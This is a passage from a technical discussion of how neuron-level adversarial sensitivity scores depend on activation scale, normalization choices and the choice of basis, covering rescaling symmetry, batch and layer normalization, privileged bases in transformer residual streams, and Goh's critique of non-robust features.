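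Other measurements can separate these cases. A latent that fires even once in a large collection of texts isn't dead, although never firing there doesn't prove that it is. Telling a robust latent from a failed search normally takes a certified bound, but the set of one-token changes is finite, so in principle a search could try them all. The Gemma 2 models in the study have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the search tries at most 1,000 candidates at each position. Trying every token at all 16 positions would take about four million runs of the model per text. Each run gives the values of all latents, so the same runs would settle the question exactly for every latent. That is far beyond the study's budget, which was a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The researchers name this as a limitation and expect that more memory or more search rounds would make the attacks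 stronger.

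## Activation scale and normalization

Even if a search always found the worst perturbation, the scale of S(x) would be largely arbitrary, because S(x) is measured in units of the neuron's own activation. Two networks with identical outputs on every input can contain the same neuron at different scales, with a sensitivity of 0.01 in one and 1,000 in the other.

### The rescaling symmetry

A ReLU neuron computes f = ReLU(z), where z = w·x + b, and each unit j in the next layer adds vⱼ·f to its own weighted sum. Multiplying w and b by any c > 0 and dividing every outgoing weight vⱼ by c leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the neuron's sensitivity by c.

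1. The weighted sum z becomes cz.
2. Since c is positive, max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z), so the activation f becomes c·f.
3. Unit j now receives (vⱼ/c)·(c·f) = vⱼ·f, the same as before, so nothing later in the network changes.
4. The new sensitivity is sup |c·f(x+δ) − c·f(x)|, which is c·S(x).

An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5 can raise the activation of the neuron with w = (3, 4) and z = −1 from 0 to 2.5. If the neuron's outgoing weight is 2, the adversary can add 5 to the next unit's sum. Rescaling the neuron by c = 100 raises its sensitivity to 250 and reduces its outgoing weight to 0.02, so the adversary can still add exactly 5.

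Each neuron can have its own c, so rescaling can put a layer's neurons in any order of raw sensitivity without changing the function the network computes, provided none of the sensitivities is zero. Raw scores for one neuron can still be compared across inputs, because c cancels from their ratio. Rescaling doesn't change scores that depend only on when a neuron switches on or off. For example, the distance from an input to the point where the neuron switches is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w, and c multiplies both. The accuracy score that Tsilivis and Kempe use depends only on the sign of the feature, which a positive c doesn't change.

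Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favors the value of c that gives a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal norms (ignoring the bias). A trained neuron therefore has a definite scale, but that scale partly reflects the penalty.

The symmetry also holds for leaky ReLU, maxout and linear units, but it fails for a sigmoid neuron, whose output cannot exceed 1. Even a sigmoid neuron's score depends on the unit of measurement the analyst chooses, since recording the activation as a percentage multiplies the score by 100.

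### The same argument about flat minima

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry to criticize a different measure, flatness. A minimum is flat if the loss changes little for weights near it, and many researchers had conjectured that a network performs well on new data if training ends at such a minimum. Unlike sensitivity, flatness concerns changes to the weights rather than the input, but rescaling affects both measures.

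A network with two positive weights, u and v, computes v·ReLU(u·x). Its only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the loss is (uv − 1)². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give the same function and zero loss. The second derivative of the loss is 2v² with respect to u and 2u² with respect to v. The sum of these, a common measure of flatness, is 4 for the first setting and 200.02 for the second, so it differs by a factor of about 50 even though the function is the same.

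Dinh and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent minimum with arbitrarily large curvature. Another measure, the volume of the region in which the loss stays low, is infinite at every minimum and so cannot distinguish between them. They could not find a similar problem for a sharpness measure that perturbs the weights only within a random subspace. They also warn that the gradient of a prediction with respect to the input depends on input preprocessing, which is a form of the same problem that arises with standardized pixels.

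Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020) replied in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* with a measure that multiplies the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example above, if ReLU(u·x) is the feature and v is the weight, the measure is v² × 2u² = 2(uv)², which is 2 for both settings.

With more than one feature, this is not enough. For a single output, the measure is the sum of the squared weights times the sum of the curvatures, so each neuron's squared weight also multiplies the other neurons' curvatures. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and outgoing weights of 1, and the target is 2. The measure is (1 + 1) × (2 + 2) = 8. Multiplying one neuron's activation by c = 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the measure to (0.01 + 1) × (200 + 2) ≈ 204. Petzka and colleagues therefore first divide each neuron in the feature layer by its spread over the sample.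 They call the divisor the variance in their theorem, but only the standard deviation cancels the scale. The variance grows by c², so dividing by it would leave a factor of 1/c. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) still described the general problem as unsolved, on the grounds that neuron-wise rescaling can change the flatness measures.

Petzka and colleagues also define their own "feature robustness". They replace the vector of features φ(x) with φ(x) + αAφ(x), where A is a matrix of norm at most 1. A model is feature robust if the average loss over the sample changes by at most some ε for every α up to a small limit. This definition perturbs the features directly, so it does not measure whether a change to the input could produce the same perturbation. If A selects one neuron, the perturbation changes that neuron's activation by a fraction α, so rescaling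 the neuron has no effect, but rescaling a neuron can change the result when A mixes several.

Their experiments also show that removing the dependence on scale is not enough to make a measure informative. They trained 110 versions of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested how strongly several measures correlated with the gap between training and test performance. Relative flatness had the strongest correlation, while the Fisher-Rao norm, the only other measure invariant to rescaling, had the weakest.

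### Four corrections for scale

Four corrections are common for the sensitivity of a feature, and each of them cancels c.

- Dividing by the feature's standard deviation over the data gives the change in units of the feature's ordinary variation. Ilyas and colleagues build this into their definitions to make them independent of scale.
- Dividing by the range, the difference between the largest and smallest activation in the data, puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. Suri and Evans scale activations this way to plot them.
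- Dividing by the activation on the unperturbed input gives a relative change. Zhang and colleagues call the average of this quantity the sensitivity ratio.
- Multiplying by the outgoing weight gives the change that the feature causes in the next layer's sum. In the last layer, this is the change in a class score.

The range depends on only two inputs. If one unusual image produces an activation of 50 in a neuron that otherwise stays between 0 and 5, the neuron's score falls by a factor of ten.

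Dividing the change in activation by the clean activation fails when the clean activation is close to zero. Suppose a neuron has clean activations of 0.01 and 1 on two images, and an attack changes both by 0.2. The ratios are 20 and 0.2, and their average of 10.1 comes almost entirely from the image on which the neuron was nearly off. If the clean activation is zero, the ratio is undefined.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements show signs of this. With perturbations of size 2 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the average ratio in a standard CIFAR-10 network was 1.09 at the output of the twelfth convolutional layer and 20.60 after the next ReLU. As the perturbation size grew from 2 to 8, the ratio before the ReLU rose smoothly to 1.54, while the ratio after it fluctuated between about 17 and 21. A ReLU cannot amplify an absolute change, because |ReLU(s) − ReLU(t)| is never more than |s − t|. It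 can raise the ratio only by reducing the clean activation in the denominator, which it does by setting negative values to zero. The jump is therefore better evidence about the correction than about error amplification, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify errors.

Multiplying by the outgoing weight is closely related to Suri and Evans's score for neurons in the penultimate layer. They compute how far a neuron's output must move to change the prediction from one class to another:

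Δ = (difference between the two class scores) / (difference between the neuron's weights on the two classes).

If the scores differ by 2 and the weights by 1, the neuron has to move by Δ = 2 to close the gap. An adversary who can move it by 0.5 in the harmful direction can close a quarter of the gap through this neuron alone. Rescaling the neuron by c multiplies both Δ and the distance the adversary can move it by c, so the fraction remains a quarter.

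Without normalization, Δ depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. When Suri and Evans turned it into a training penalty, they subtracted the neuron's mean activation and divided by its standard deviation. They report that training directly on this penalty can still fail because the model inflates its class scores or makes its weights extremely small, so they used a modified penalty.

Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, needs no correction for scale, since f and c·f carry the same information. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) uses it to score individual neurons, and finds a clear difference between a standard and an adversarially trained network as early as the second convolutional layer. However, the score does not give the size of the change in activation.

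### Three units and three rankings

Suppose the largest change an adversary can cause in each of three units is known exactly.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Change times outgoing weight | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

From most to least sensitive, the raw order is A, B, C. The order by standard deviation is C, B, A, and the order by outgoing weight is B, C, A.

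Rescaling can change the raw order. With c = 10, unit C has a largest change of 3.0, a standard deviation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.05, so it moves from last place to first, while its other two scores stay at 3.0 and 0.15.

The scores based on standard deviation and outgoing weight are both invariant to rescaling, but they measure different things. Dividing by the standard deviation shows whether the adversary can push a unit outside its normal behavior, while multiplying by the outgoing weight shows how far that push moves the output. The second score equals the first multiplied by the product of the standard deviation and the outgoing weight, which is how much the unit's ordinary variation moves the output. This product is 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.05 for C. An adversary can push C three standard deviations from its usual value, but B is the more effective target because C has so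 little effect on the output.

Dividing by the standard deviation is the better choice for testing whether a feature keeps its usual meaning under attack. Studies of misclassification are better served by scaling by the outgoing weight, but this is exact only in the last layer. In earlier layers, a unit has many outgoing weights, and later nonlinear units can block or enlarge its effect.

### Rare features and dead units

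Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare features look very sensitive. Suppose a unit equals a with probability p and is otherwise zero. Its mean is ap, its variance is a²p(1 − p), and switching it on changes it by a. In standard deviations, the change is

a / (a·√(p(1 − p))) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

The height a cancels, as it should, but the frequency p remains.

| Share of inputs on which the unit is on | Change in standard deviations | Change as a share of the range |
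|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 1 |

Normalization causes the same effect in robust usefulness. Suppose the two labels are equally common and a unit switches on only in class +1. An adversary who can switch the unit on or off at will turns it off in class +1 and on in class −1. If the unit is normally on for a fraction p of inputs, its robust usefulness is then −1/(2√(p(1 − p))), which is −1 when p is 50% and about −5 when p is 1%. The adversary has complete control over the unit in both cases, so the difference comes only from how often the unit is on.

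Ranking sparse autoencoder latents by a score in standard deviations tends to put the rarest ones first, even if an adversary can switch all of them on equally easily. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A latent that almost never fires carries a surprising signal when it does, and the score reflects that. But if two units have the same activation when on and the same outgoing weight, switching on either one changes the next layer's sum by the same amount.

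Standard deviation estimates are also unreliable for units that rarely fire. A unit that is on for 0.1% of inputs has about a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 1,000. Its estimated score is 31.6 if it fires once and 22.4 if it fires twice.

If the unit never fires in the sample, its standard deviation is zero. Its score is then undefined (0/0) if the unit is truly dead, and infinite if an adversarial input can activate it, because a positive change is divided by zero. Suri and Evans encountered a related problem when they ordered the 512 penultimate neurons of a network by Δ and attacked each one. In adversarially trained networks, attacks generally succeeded less often as Δ rose, but this trend no longer held past about the 400th neuron. They attribute this to neurons with almost no variance, whose Δ values no input is likely to reach.

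Adding a small constant to the standard deviation is a common way to avoid dividing by zero, but it makes the score depend on scale again. With a constant of 0.01, a unit with a change of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.001 scores about 27. Multiplying the unit's activations by 10 raises the score to 150, although the true ratio is 300 in both cases. It is safer to list dead and nearly dead units separately, with their raw changes and the number of inputs on which they fired.

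### When robustness is just variance

Goh's plot comparing directions for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10 shows an extreme effect of dividing by the standard deviation. Each direction is a principal component, a unit vector a along which the images vary independently of the other components. An ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can change a·x by at most ε along any component a, so the raw sensitivities are all equal.

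The standard deviation of a·x is the component's singular value, which Goh writes as λ. Dividing by it gives a sensitivity of ε/λ. With ε = 0.5, components with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 have sensitivities of 0.05, 0.5 and 5. Goh plots the logarithm of λ as the robustness of each component, so the robustness and variance rankings are identical by construction.

The ranking matters in practice because a small budget along a low-variance direction can overwhelm the differences between natural images. But the plot's robustness axis is computed from the data alone, without a trained network. The plot's empirical result is that the low-variance components were also less useful. The robustness ranking could differ under an ℓ∞ adversary, which can move a·x by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of a, because that sum varies between components.

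Tsilivis and Kempe similarly find that features with large eigenvalues are robust, but their accuracy score doesn't guarantee this result because it doesn't depend on a feature's scale.

### Which data set the scale

A feature's standard deviation depends on the dataset used to measure it. Suppose a sports latent fires on 1% of general web text but on half of the articles in a sports archive. Switching it on is a change of about 10 standard deviations on the web text and 2 on the archive. Scores that use standard deviations from different datasets are therefore not comparable, even for the same feature in the same network.

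Whether the standard deviation is measured on clean or attacked data matters just as much. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that adversarial images produce larger means and variances inside a network than clean images do. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean images and 0.8 on attacked ones, a change of 1.0 equals 2.0 clean standard deviations but only 1.25 attacked ones. The clean value is the better default because an attack that moves a feature a lot also tends to increase its spread on attacked data, so dividing by the attacked value understates the attack's effect.

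Many networks normalize activations internally with batch normalization, but the scale problem remains. Batch normalization subtracts a mean μ from a channel's activation h and divides by √(σ² + η), where σ² is the variance and η is a small constant. It then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. Multiplying the channel's incoming weights by a positive constant c also multiplies μ and σ by c, so the change cancels apart from the effect of η. But one can still multiply γ and β by c and divide the outgoing weights by c. If a ReLU follows the normalization, this leaves the network's output unchanged, just as the original symmetry does.

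At test time, μ and σ² are usually stored averages from training. As *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) explains, this makes each image's output independent of the other images in the batch. The layer then only shifts and rescales each channel by fixed amounts, and S(x) is well defined.

If the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch, S(x) depends on the other images in the batch as well as on x. Suppose a channel has activations of 1, 1, 3 and 3 on four images. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the third image has a normalized activation of 1 (ignoring η, γ and β). If an adversary changes only the fourth image and raises its activation to 7, the mean becomes 3 and the normalized activation of the third image falls to 0.

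Attackers can exploit this link by perturbing some images in a batch to change how the network classifies others. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies this attack on systems that update their normalization on incoming test data. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), malicious images in a batch changed the distribution of means and variances mainly in the last few layers.

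Batch statistics can also hide sensitivity. If an attack raises all four activations by 5, the mean also rises by 5 and the normalized values don't change, so measuring the channel after normalization gives a sensitivity of zero. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) compares stored and batch statistics for a whole classifier. On MNIST, accuracy under an iterative attack was 7% with stored statistics and 69% with batch statistics, even though batch statistics lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper attributes the gain to stored statistics becoming inaccurate when an attack shifts the inputs. If the attack used gradients from the network with stored statistics, some of the gain could also come from the mismatch between that network and the one using batch statistics.

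Some adversarially trained networks have two batch normalization layers at each position, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) describes this design and shows that the two kinds of image produce clearly different channel statistics. Comparing f(x) through the clean layer with f(x+δ) through the adversarial layer therefore mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of changing the function. Sending both inputs through the same layer avoids this problem.

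Besides changing the scale of activations, normalization layers affect how robust a network is. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) finds that batch normalization and its variants all make networks more vulnerable, and argues that they shift the network towards non-robust features. In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) found that adversarially fine-tuning only the batch normalization layers of a CIFAR-10 network gave it some robustness, but training only those layers in a network with random weights did not. Fine-tuning can affect robustness despite the rescaling symmetry because it changes γ and β without making the opposite change to the outgoing weights.

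### Layer normalization

Layer normalization computes the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer for a single input, so a unit's normalized value depends on the other units in the layer but not on the rest of the batch. Suppose four units have activations 1, 1, 3 and 3 on one input. If a perturbation raises only the fourth unit to 7, the normalized value of the third falls from 1 to 0. Measuring the third unit before normalization would miss this change, because its activation there is still 3.

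One can no longer rescale a single unit before the normalization and compensate in its outgoing weight, because the change alters the mean and standard deviation for the whole layer. The normalization does cancel a factor c applied to all the units. The normalized values usually pass through a learned scale for each unit, after which a single unit can be rescaled again. Anyone reporting a score for one unit in such a network therefore needs to specify whether it refers to the value before or after normalization. Later layers receive the value after normalization, but part of its sensitivity may come from other units.

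### How much rankings change in practice

The three-unit example shows that rankings can reverse, but direct evidence of how often this happens in trained networks is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues define a raw score, which they use to rank neurons, and a ratio, which they use to compare layers. Suri and Evans rank neurons by the unscaled Δ. They standardize Δ in the first version of a training penalty, then replace that version with one that doesn't contain Δ. Neither paper ranks the same neurons on both scales and compares the lists.

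The closest available test of normalization is the rank correlation that Zhang and colleagues computed between a penultimate neuron's raw sensitivity and its contribution to the wrong class, measured as activation times outgoing weight. On CIFAR-10, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten classes. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, it was above 0.40 for just over half of the 200 classes they used. These correlations are far from 1, so the choice of score affects how neurons rank. But the contribution score uses the activation itself rather than the change in it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

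Testing directly how far a claim about the "most sensitive" neurons depends on the correction would take little compute. Once an attack has produced the raw changes, the other scores can be calculated from each neuron's standard deviation, range, clean activations and outgoing weights, without further attacks. The test would then measure the rank correlations between the resulting lists.

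## Dependence on the choice of basis

Unlike rescaling, which changes one neuron at a time, a change of basis mixes neurons. This mixing can replace two equally sensitive features with one fragile and one robust feature without changing the network's outputs, and correcting for scale does not remove this effect.

### The argument from the linear readout

Let the representation r be the vector of neuron activations at the penultimate layer, and let W and b be the weights and bias of the final linear layer, so the class scores are W·r + b. The argument against overinterpreting neuron scores has four steps.

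1. The classifier uses r only through the product W·r.
2. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace r with M·r and W with W·M⁻¹. Since (W·M⁻¹)·(M·r) = W·r, every class score on every input stays the same.
3. The coordinates of M·r generally have different sensitivities from the coordinates of r.
4. A neuron's sensitivity therefore depends partly on the coordinates of the representation, which the network's outputs do not determine.

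The rescaling symmetry is the case where M is diagonal and positive. Rotations are more interesting because they preserve the lengths of representation vectors and the angles between them. Weight decay favors a particular scale for each neuron, but it doesn't favor any rotation of the final layer, because rotating W leaves the sum of its squared weights unchanged.

The first three steps are algebra. The conclusion is only that claims about the whole representation, such as "this layer contains no robust features", do not follow from a list of neuron scores. Each neuron is still a function of the input, and its sensitivity is a fact about that function.

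### Two neurons in two bases

The Jacobian J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the neurons with respect to the input. A small perturbation δ changes r by about J·δ. Any unit vector u defines a feature u·r, and an ℓ2 adversary with budget ε can change that feature by about

ε·‖Jᵀu‖ = ε·√(uᵀJJᵀu).

Suppose a layer has two neurons and JJᵀ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The ones on the diagonal mean that both gradients have length 1, and the 0.9 means that they are about 26 degrees apart.

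| Feature | Direction u | Linearized sensitivity per unit of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| s = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 | 45° | √1.9 ≈ 1.38 |
| d = (r₁ − r₂)/√2 | −45° | √0.1 ≈ 0.32 |

A perturbation that raises one neuron's activation usually raises the other's almost as much, so their sum changes a lot and their difference hardly changes. The layer's two features are equally sensitive in the neuron basis, but in the sum-and-difference basis, the sum is 4.4 times as sensitive as the difference.

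The classifier works equally well with either pair. For example, a class score of 3r₁ + r₂ can also be written as 2.83s + 1.41d. At r = (2, 1), s is 2.12 and d is 0.71, and both formulas give 7.

A direction at angle θ to the first axis has sensitivity √(1 + 0.9·sin 2θ), so rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives features with sensitivities of 1.26 and 0.65. Dividing each sensitivity by the feature's standard deviation doesn't determine which pair of features to use. If the two neurons are uncorrelated over the data and each has a standard deviation of 1, then s and d also have standard deviations of 1, so the division leaves all four scores in the table unchanged.

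Rotating the basis can also hide differences between neurons. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons with orthogonal gradients, half with sensitivity 2 and half with sensitivity 0. A random direction has a sensitivity close to √2, and about 95% of random directions fall between 1.28 and 1.53. Someone who read this layer in a random basis would find 256 moderately sensitive features and miss the 128 neurons that no small perturbation can move. So the argument gives no reason to prefer random directions to neurons, but it does imply that a preference for neurons needs support from something other than the network's outputs.

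### Where the architecture singles out neurons

The main objection is that some bases are what researchers call privileged, meaning that something in the architecture or the training makes their directions different from random ones. Elementwise activation functions are the clearest example, because they act on each neuron separately.

A ReLU maps the pre-activations z = (1, −1) to (1, 0). Rotating z into sum and difference coordinates first gives (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation has changed the function, so no later layer can be relied on to undo it. The effect of rotating a representation therefore depends on where it sits in the network.

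| Representation | Computed by | Read by | Effect of a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | A linear map | An elementwise nonlinearity | Changes the network's function |
| Penultimate activations after a ReLU | An elementwise nonlinearity | A linear map | The final layer can undo it, but a ReLU cannot produce the rotated values |
| Residual stream of a transformer | Linear maps | Linear maps, usually after a normalization | Neighbouring weights can undo it, apart from the normalization |

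The change-of-basis argument is correct for the penultimate layer, but it covers only how the classifier uses the activations. If r = (0, 2), then d = −1.41, which a ReLU cannot output. The rotated classifier therefore needs an extra matrix between the ReLU and the final layer, so it computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. The same is true of post-ReLU activations in earlier layers, since the next weight matrix is also applied to them linearly.

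Two recent papers suggest that training does respond to the nonlinearity. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) replaces the usual activation functions with ones that act along directions other than the neuron axes. The activations then cluster around only those new directions, which is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate linear maps and elementwise nonlinearities, on clustered data and finds neurons that specialize in one cluster. As a control, it randomizes the directions of each neuron's weights within the relevant subspaces but keeps their lengths, and almost no neuron then reaches the same threshold of specialization. However, the clustered data are much simpler than photographs or text.

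### Neurons and random directions in image classifiers

The first experiments on this question, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), gave the opposite result. The paper, which also introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared the test images that most strongly activated single neurons with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. It did this for a network trained on handwritten digits and for AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs. In both, the images for a random direction seemed to share a visible property just as often as the images for a neuron. The paper concluded that the space of activations carries the meaning, rather than the individual units.

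This comparison was made by eye, without a count, and used only the few images at the top of each ranking. Images that lie far out in the same direction of a representation are likely to have something in common, whatever the direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how a change of basis affects the number of units that match human concepts. They marked the regions of each image where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with human labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap of the two regions was more than 4% of their combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. The rotated representation had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. With partial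 rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased.

The rotation cannot have removed information, because the rest of the network could undo it. Bau and colleagues make this point and conclude that interpretability is separate from discriminative power. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, reports a significant drop in interpretability for both rotated networks.

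The two findings are compatible. A fifth of the detectors remained after the rotation, so random directions sometimes match a concept, and a few hand-picked rows of images could easily look convincing. The count is stronger evidence of how often this happens, but it depends on the list of labelled concepts. A unit that responds to something outside the list is counted as uninterpretable in either basis.

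### The residual stream of transformers

The change-of-basis argument is strongest for language models. A transformer passes information between its layers through the residual stream, a vector to which each layer adds its output. Every layer reads from and writes to this vector through linear maps, with no elementwise nonlinearity to prevent one from rotating the stream and adjusting the neighbouring weights to compensate. In theory, the stream's coordinates should therefore be arbitrary.

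Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that the coordinates of the residual stream are not equivalent to arbitrary directions. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values. A feature pointing in a random direction should instead spread over all the coordinates.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for one with heavy tails. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations. A kurtosis of 3 would not rule out features aligned with the basis, because normally distributed features would give that value in any basis.

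Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause.

- Layer normalization depends on the coordinates, but replacing it with a version that works identically in every rotated basis left the tails at least as heavy.
- Limited numerical precision might reward keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the weights of a trained model barely changed its loss, and models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original.

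The remaining possible cause was Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's own gradient history, so the result of training depends on the coordinates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates before training and rotating them back afterwards gives the same model.

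Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, until both reached the same loss, which took SGD about sixteen times as many steps. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. They call the result conclusive. It is convincing for this model, but repeating the test on a large model would be impractical if SGD again needed sixteen times as many steps.

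A coordinate can take extreme values without being meaningful. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether coordinates are meaningful in 12 language models. For each unit of a target, such as another model, they used some of the sentences to pick the coordinate that correlated best with that unit, then measured the correlation on the other sentences. They repeated this after rotating the coordinates at random, and again after a rotation optimized for the match.

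Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but positive for all 12 pairs of models. The original coordinates also matched human brain responses and linguistic properties, such as verb agreement or the pleasantness of a word, better than randomly rotated ones did. The optimized rotation matched every target better than the original coordinates in every model, and much better when the target was another model or a linguistic property. de Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical".

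Most of the advantage came from training. In small models it averaged 0.003 before training, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues also cite work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) on vision networks, where the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. This fits the difference in architecture, since convolutional networks apply elementwise nonlinearities to the units that define those axes and the residual stream has none.

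In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) describes the residual stream as even less privileged. The preprint compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructs another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. Applying a single rotation, fitted to a batch of activations, makes the SAE work almost as well as it does on its own network. McCann reports that these rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

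That last claim is weaker evidence against meaningful axes than it seems. McCann measures the distance between the rotation and the identity matrix, and finds that it matches the √(2d) expected for a random rotation in d dimensions. But a matrix that reorders the coordinates, leaving none in place, is at exactly the same distance, so two networks could share all their axes in a different order and still look randomly rotated on this measure. McCann's other measure compares eigenvalues. It also has little power to tell the two cases apart, because the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are spread almost as evenly as those of a random rotation. de Varda and colleagues match coordinates in any order, so their test can detect a small amount of shared structure that McCann's would miss.

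### Privileged for meaning or for sensitivity

The evidence for treating individual coordinates as units is reasonable for neurons in image classifiers and transformer MLP layers, but weak for coordinates of the residual stream. These experiments test how well a direction matches a concept, how extreme its values are, or whether it recurs in another network, but none of them measures sensitivity.

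A basis can be privileged in all these respects and still mislead us about what an adversary can do. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 might detect fur and neuron 2 pointed ears, each with perfect reliability on natural images. Their gradients would still be 26 degrees apart, and their difference would still be three times as robust as either neuron. Calling the neurons the layer's real features is defensible, but the classifier can still use their difference.

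One could easily adapt the rotation test of Bau and colleagues by computing the linearized sensitivities of all the neurons in a layer, applying random rotations, and comparing the spread of the scores before and after. In the example with 256 neurons, the scores range from 0 to 2 in the neuron basis and cluster around 1.41 after a rotation, so the neuron basis would be clearly special for sensitivity. If the spread were about the same in both, the neurons would be no better than random directions for this purpose, however interpretable they were.

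### Goh's ensemble and mixture

The choice of basis also affects which features count as useful and non-robust. None of the principal components in Goh's plot of trucks and frogs was both useful and non-robust, but he found two ways to combine them into a feature that was.

The first is an ensemble. Goh took every component whose robustness fell below a threshold, flipped signs so that each correlated positively with the label, and added them up. Suppose there are 100 uncorrelated features with variance one and orthogonal gradients, each with usefulness 0.05 and sensitivity 1 under an ℓ2 adversary. Their sum has standard deviation 10, so the normalized ensemble has usefulness 100 × 0.05/10 = 0.5. Its sensitivity is √100/10 = 1, the same as that of each feature. The ensemble is therefore much more useful than any single feature, but its robust usefulness is still negative, at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.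 Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind.

The second mixes a feature that is useful and robust with one that is neither. Suppose f₁ has usefulness 0.8 and sensitivity 0.2, and f₂ has usefulness 0 and sensitivity 3. Both features are linear, and they are uncorrelated with orthogonal gradients. The adversary is again ℓ2. The mixture is m₁ = 0.9f₁ + 0.436f₂, where the squared weights sum to 1 so that m₁ has variance 1.

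- Its usefulness is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.436 × 0 = 0.72.
- Its sensitivity is √((0.9 × 0.2)² + (0.436 × 3)²) = 1.32.
- Its robust usefulness is 0.72 − 1.32 = −0.60.

By the definitions, m₁ is a useful, non-robust feature, but all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature f₁. Nearly all of its sensitivity comes from f₂, which carries no information about the label. A much smaller weight on f₂ would be enough to make the mixture non-robust. At a weight of 0.25, f₂ accounts for a sixteenth of the mixture's variance, and the robust usefulness is already down to zero.

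The mixture is half of a rotated basis. The other half is m₂ = 0.436f₁ − 0.9f₂.

| Feature | Usefulness | Sensitivity | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| f₂ | 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 |
| m₁ | 0.72 | 1.32 | −0.60 |
| m₂ | 0.35 | 2.70 | −2.35 |

The first basis has one robust, useful feature and one useless feature, while both features in the second are useful and non-robust. A classifier that predicts the sign of f₁ is fairly robust, and it is identical to one that predicts the sign of 0.9m₁ + 0.436m₂. If a network's two neurons were m₁ and m₂, scoring them one by one would not reveal f₁.

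Goh calls the mixture a flaw in the definition of robust usefulness. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow it but reply that their experiments rule it out as an explanation of their results. They cite the relabelling experiment, in which a classifier trained on perturbed images with consistently wrong labels still classified many ordinary images correctly.

In the two-feature example, the perturbation that changes m₁ most moves f₂ by 2.97 and f₁ by 0.03. After the attack, f₂ agrees with the new, wrong label, while f₁ still agrees with the true one. A classifier trained on these images learns to follow f₂ and to use f₁ with its sign reversed. On ordinary test images, f₂ does not predict the label and the reversed f₁ predicts the wrong class, so the classifier does worse than chance. The real classifier did much better than chance, so the perturbations must have changed something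 that predicts the label.

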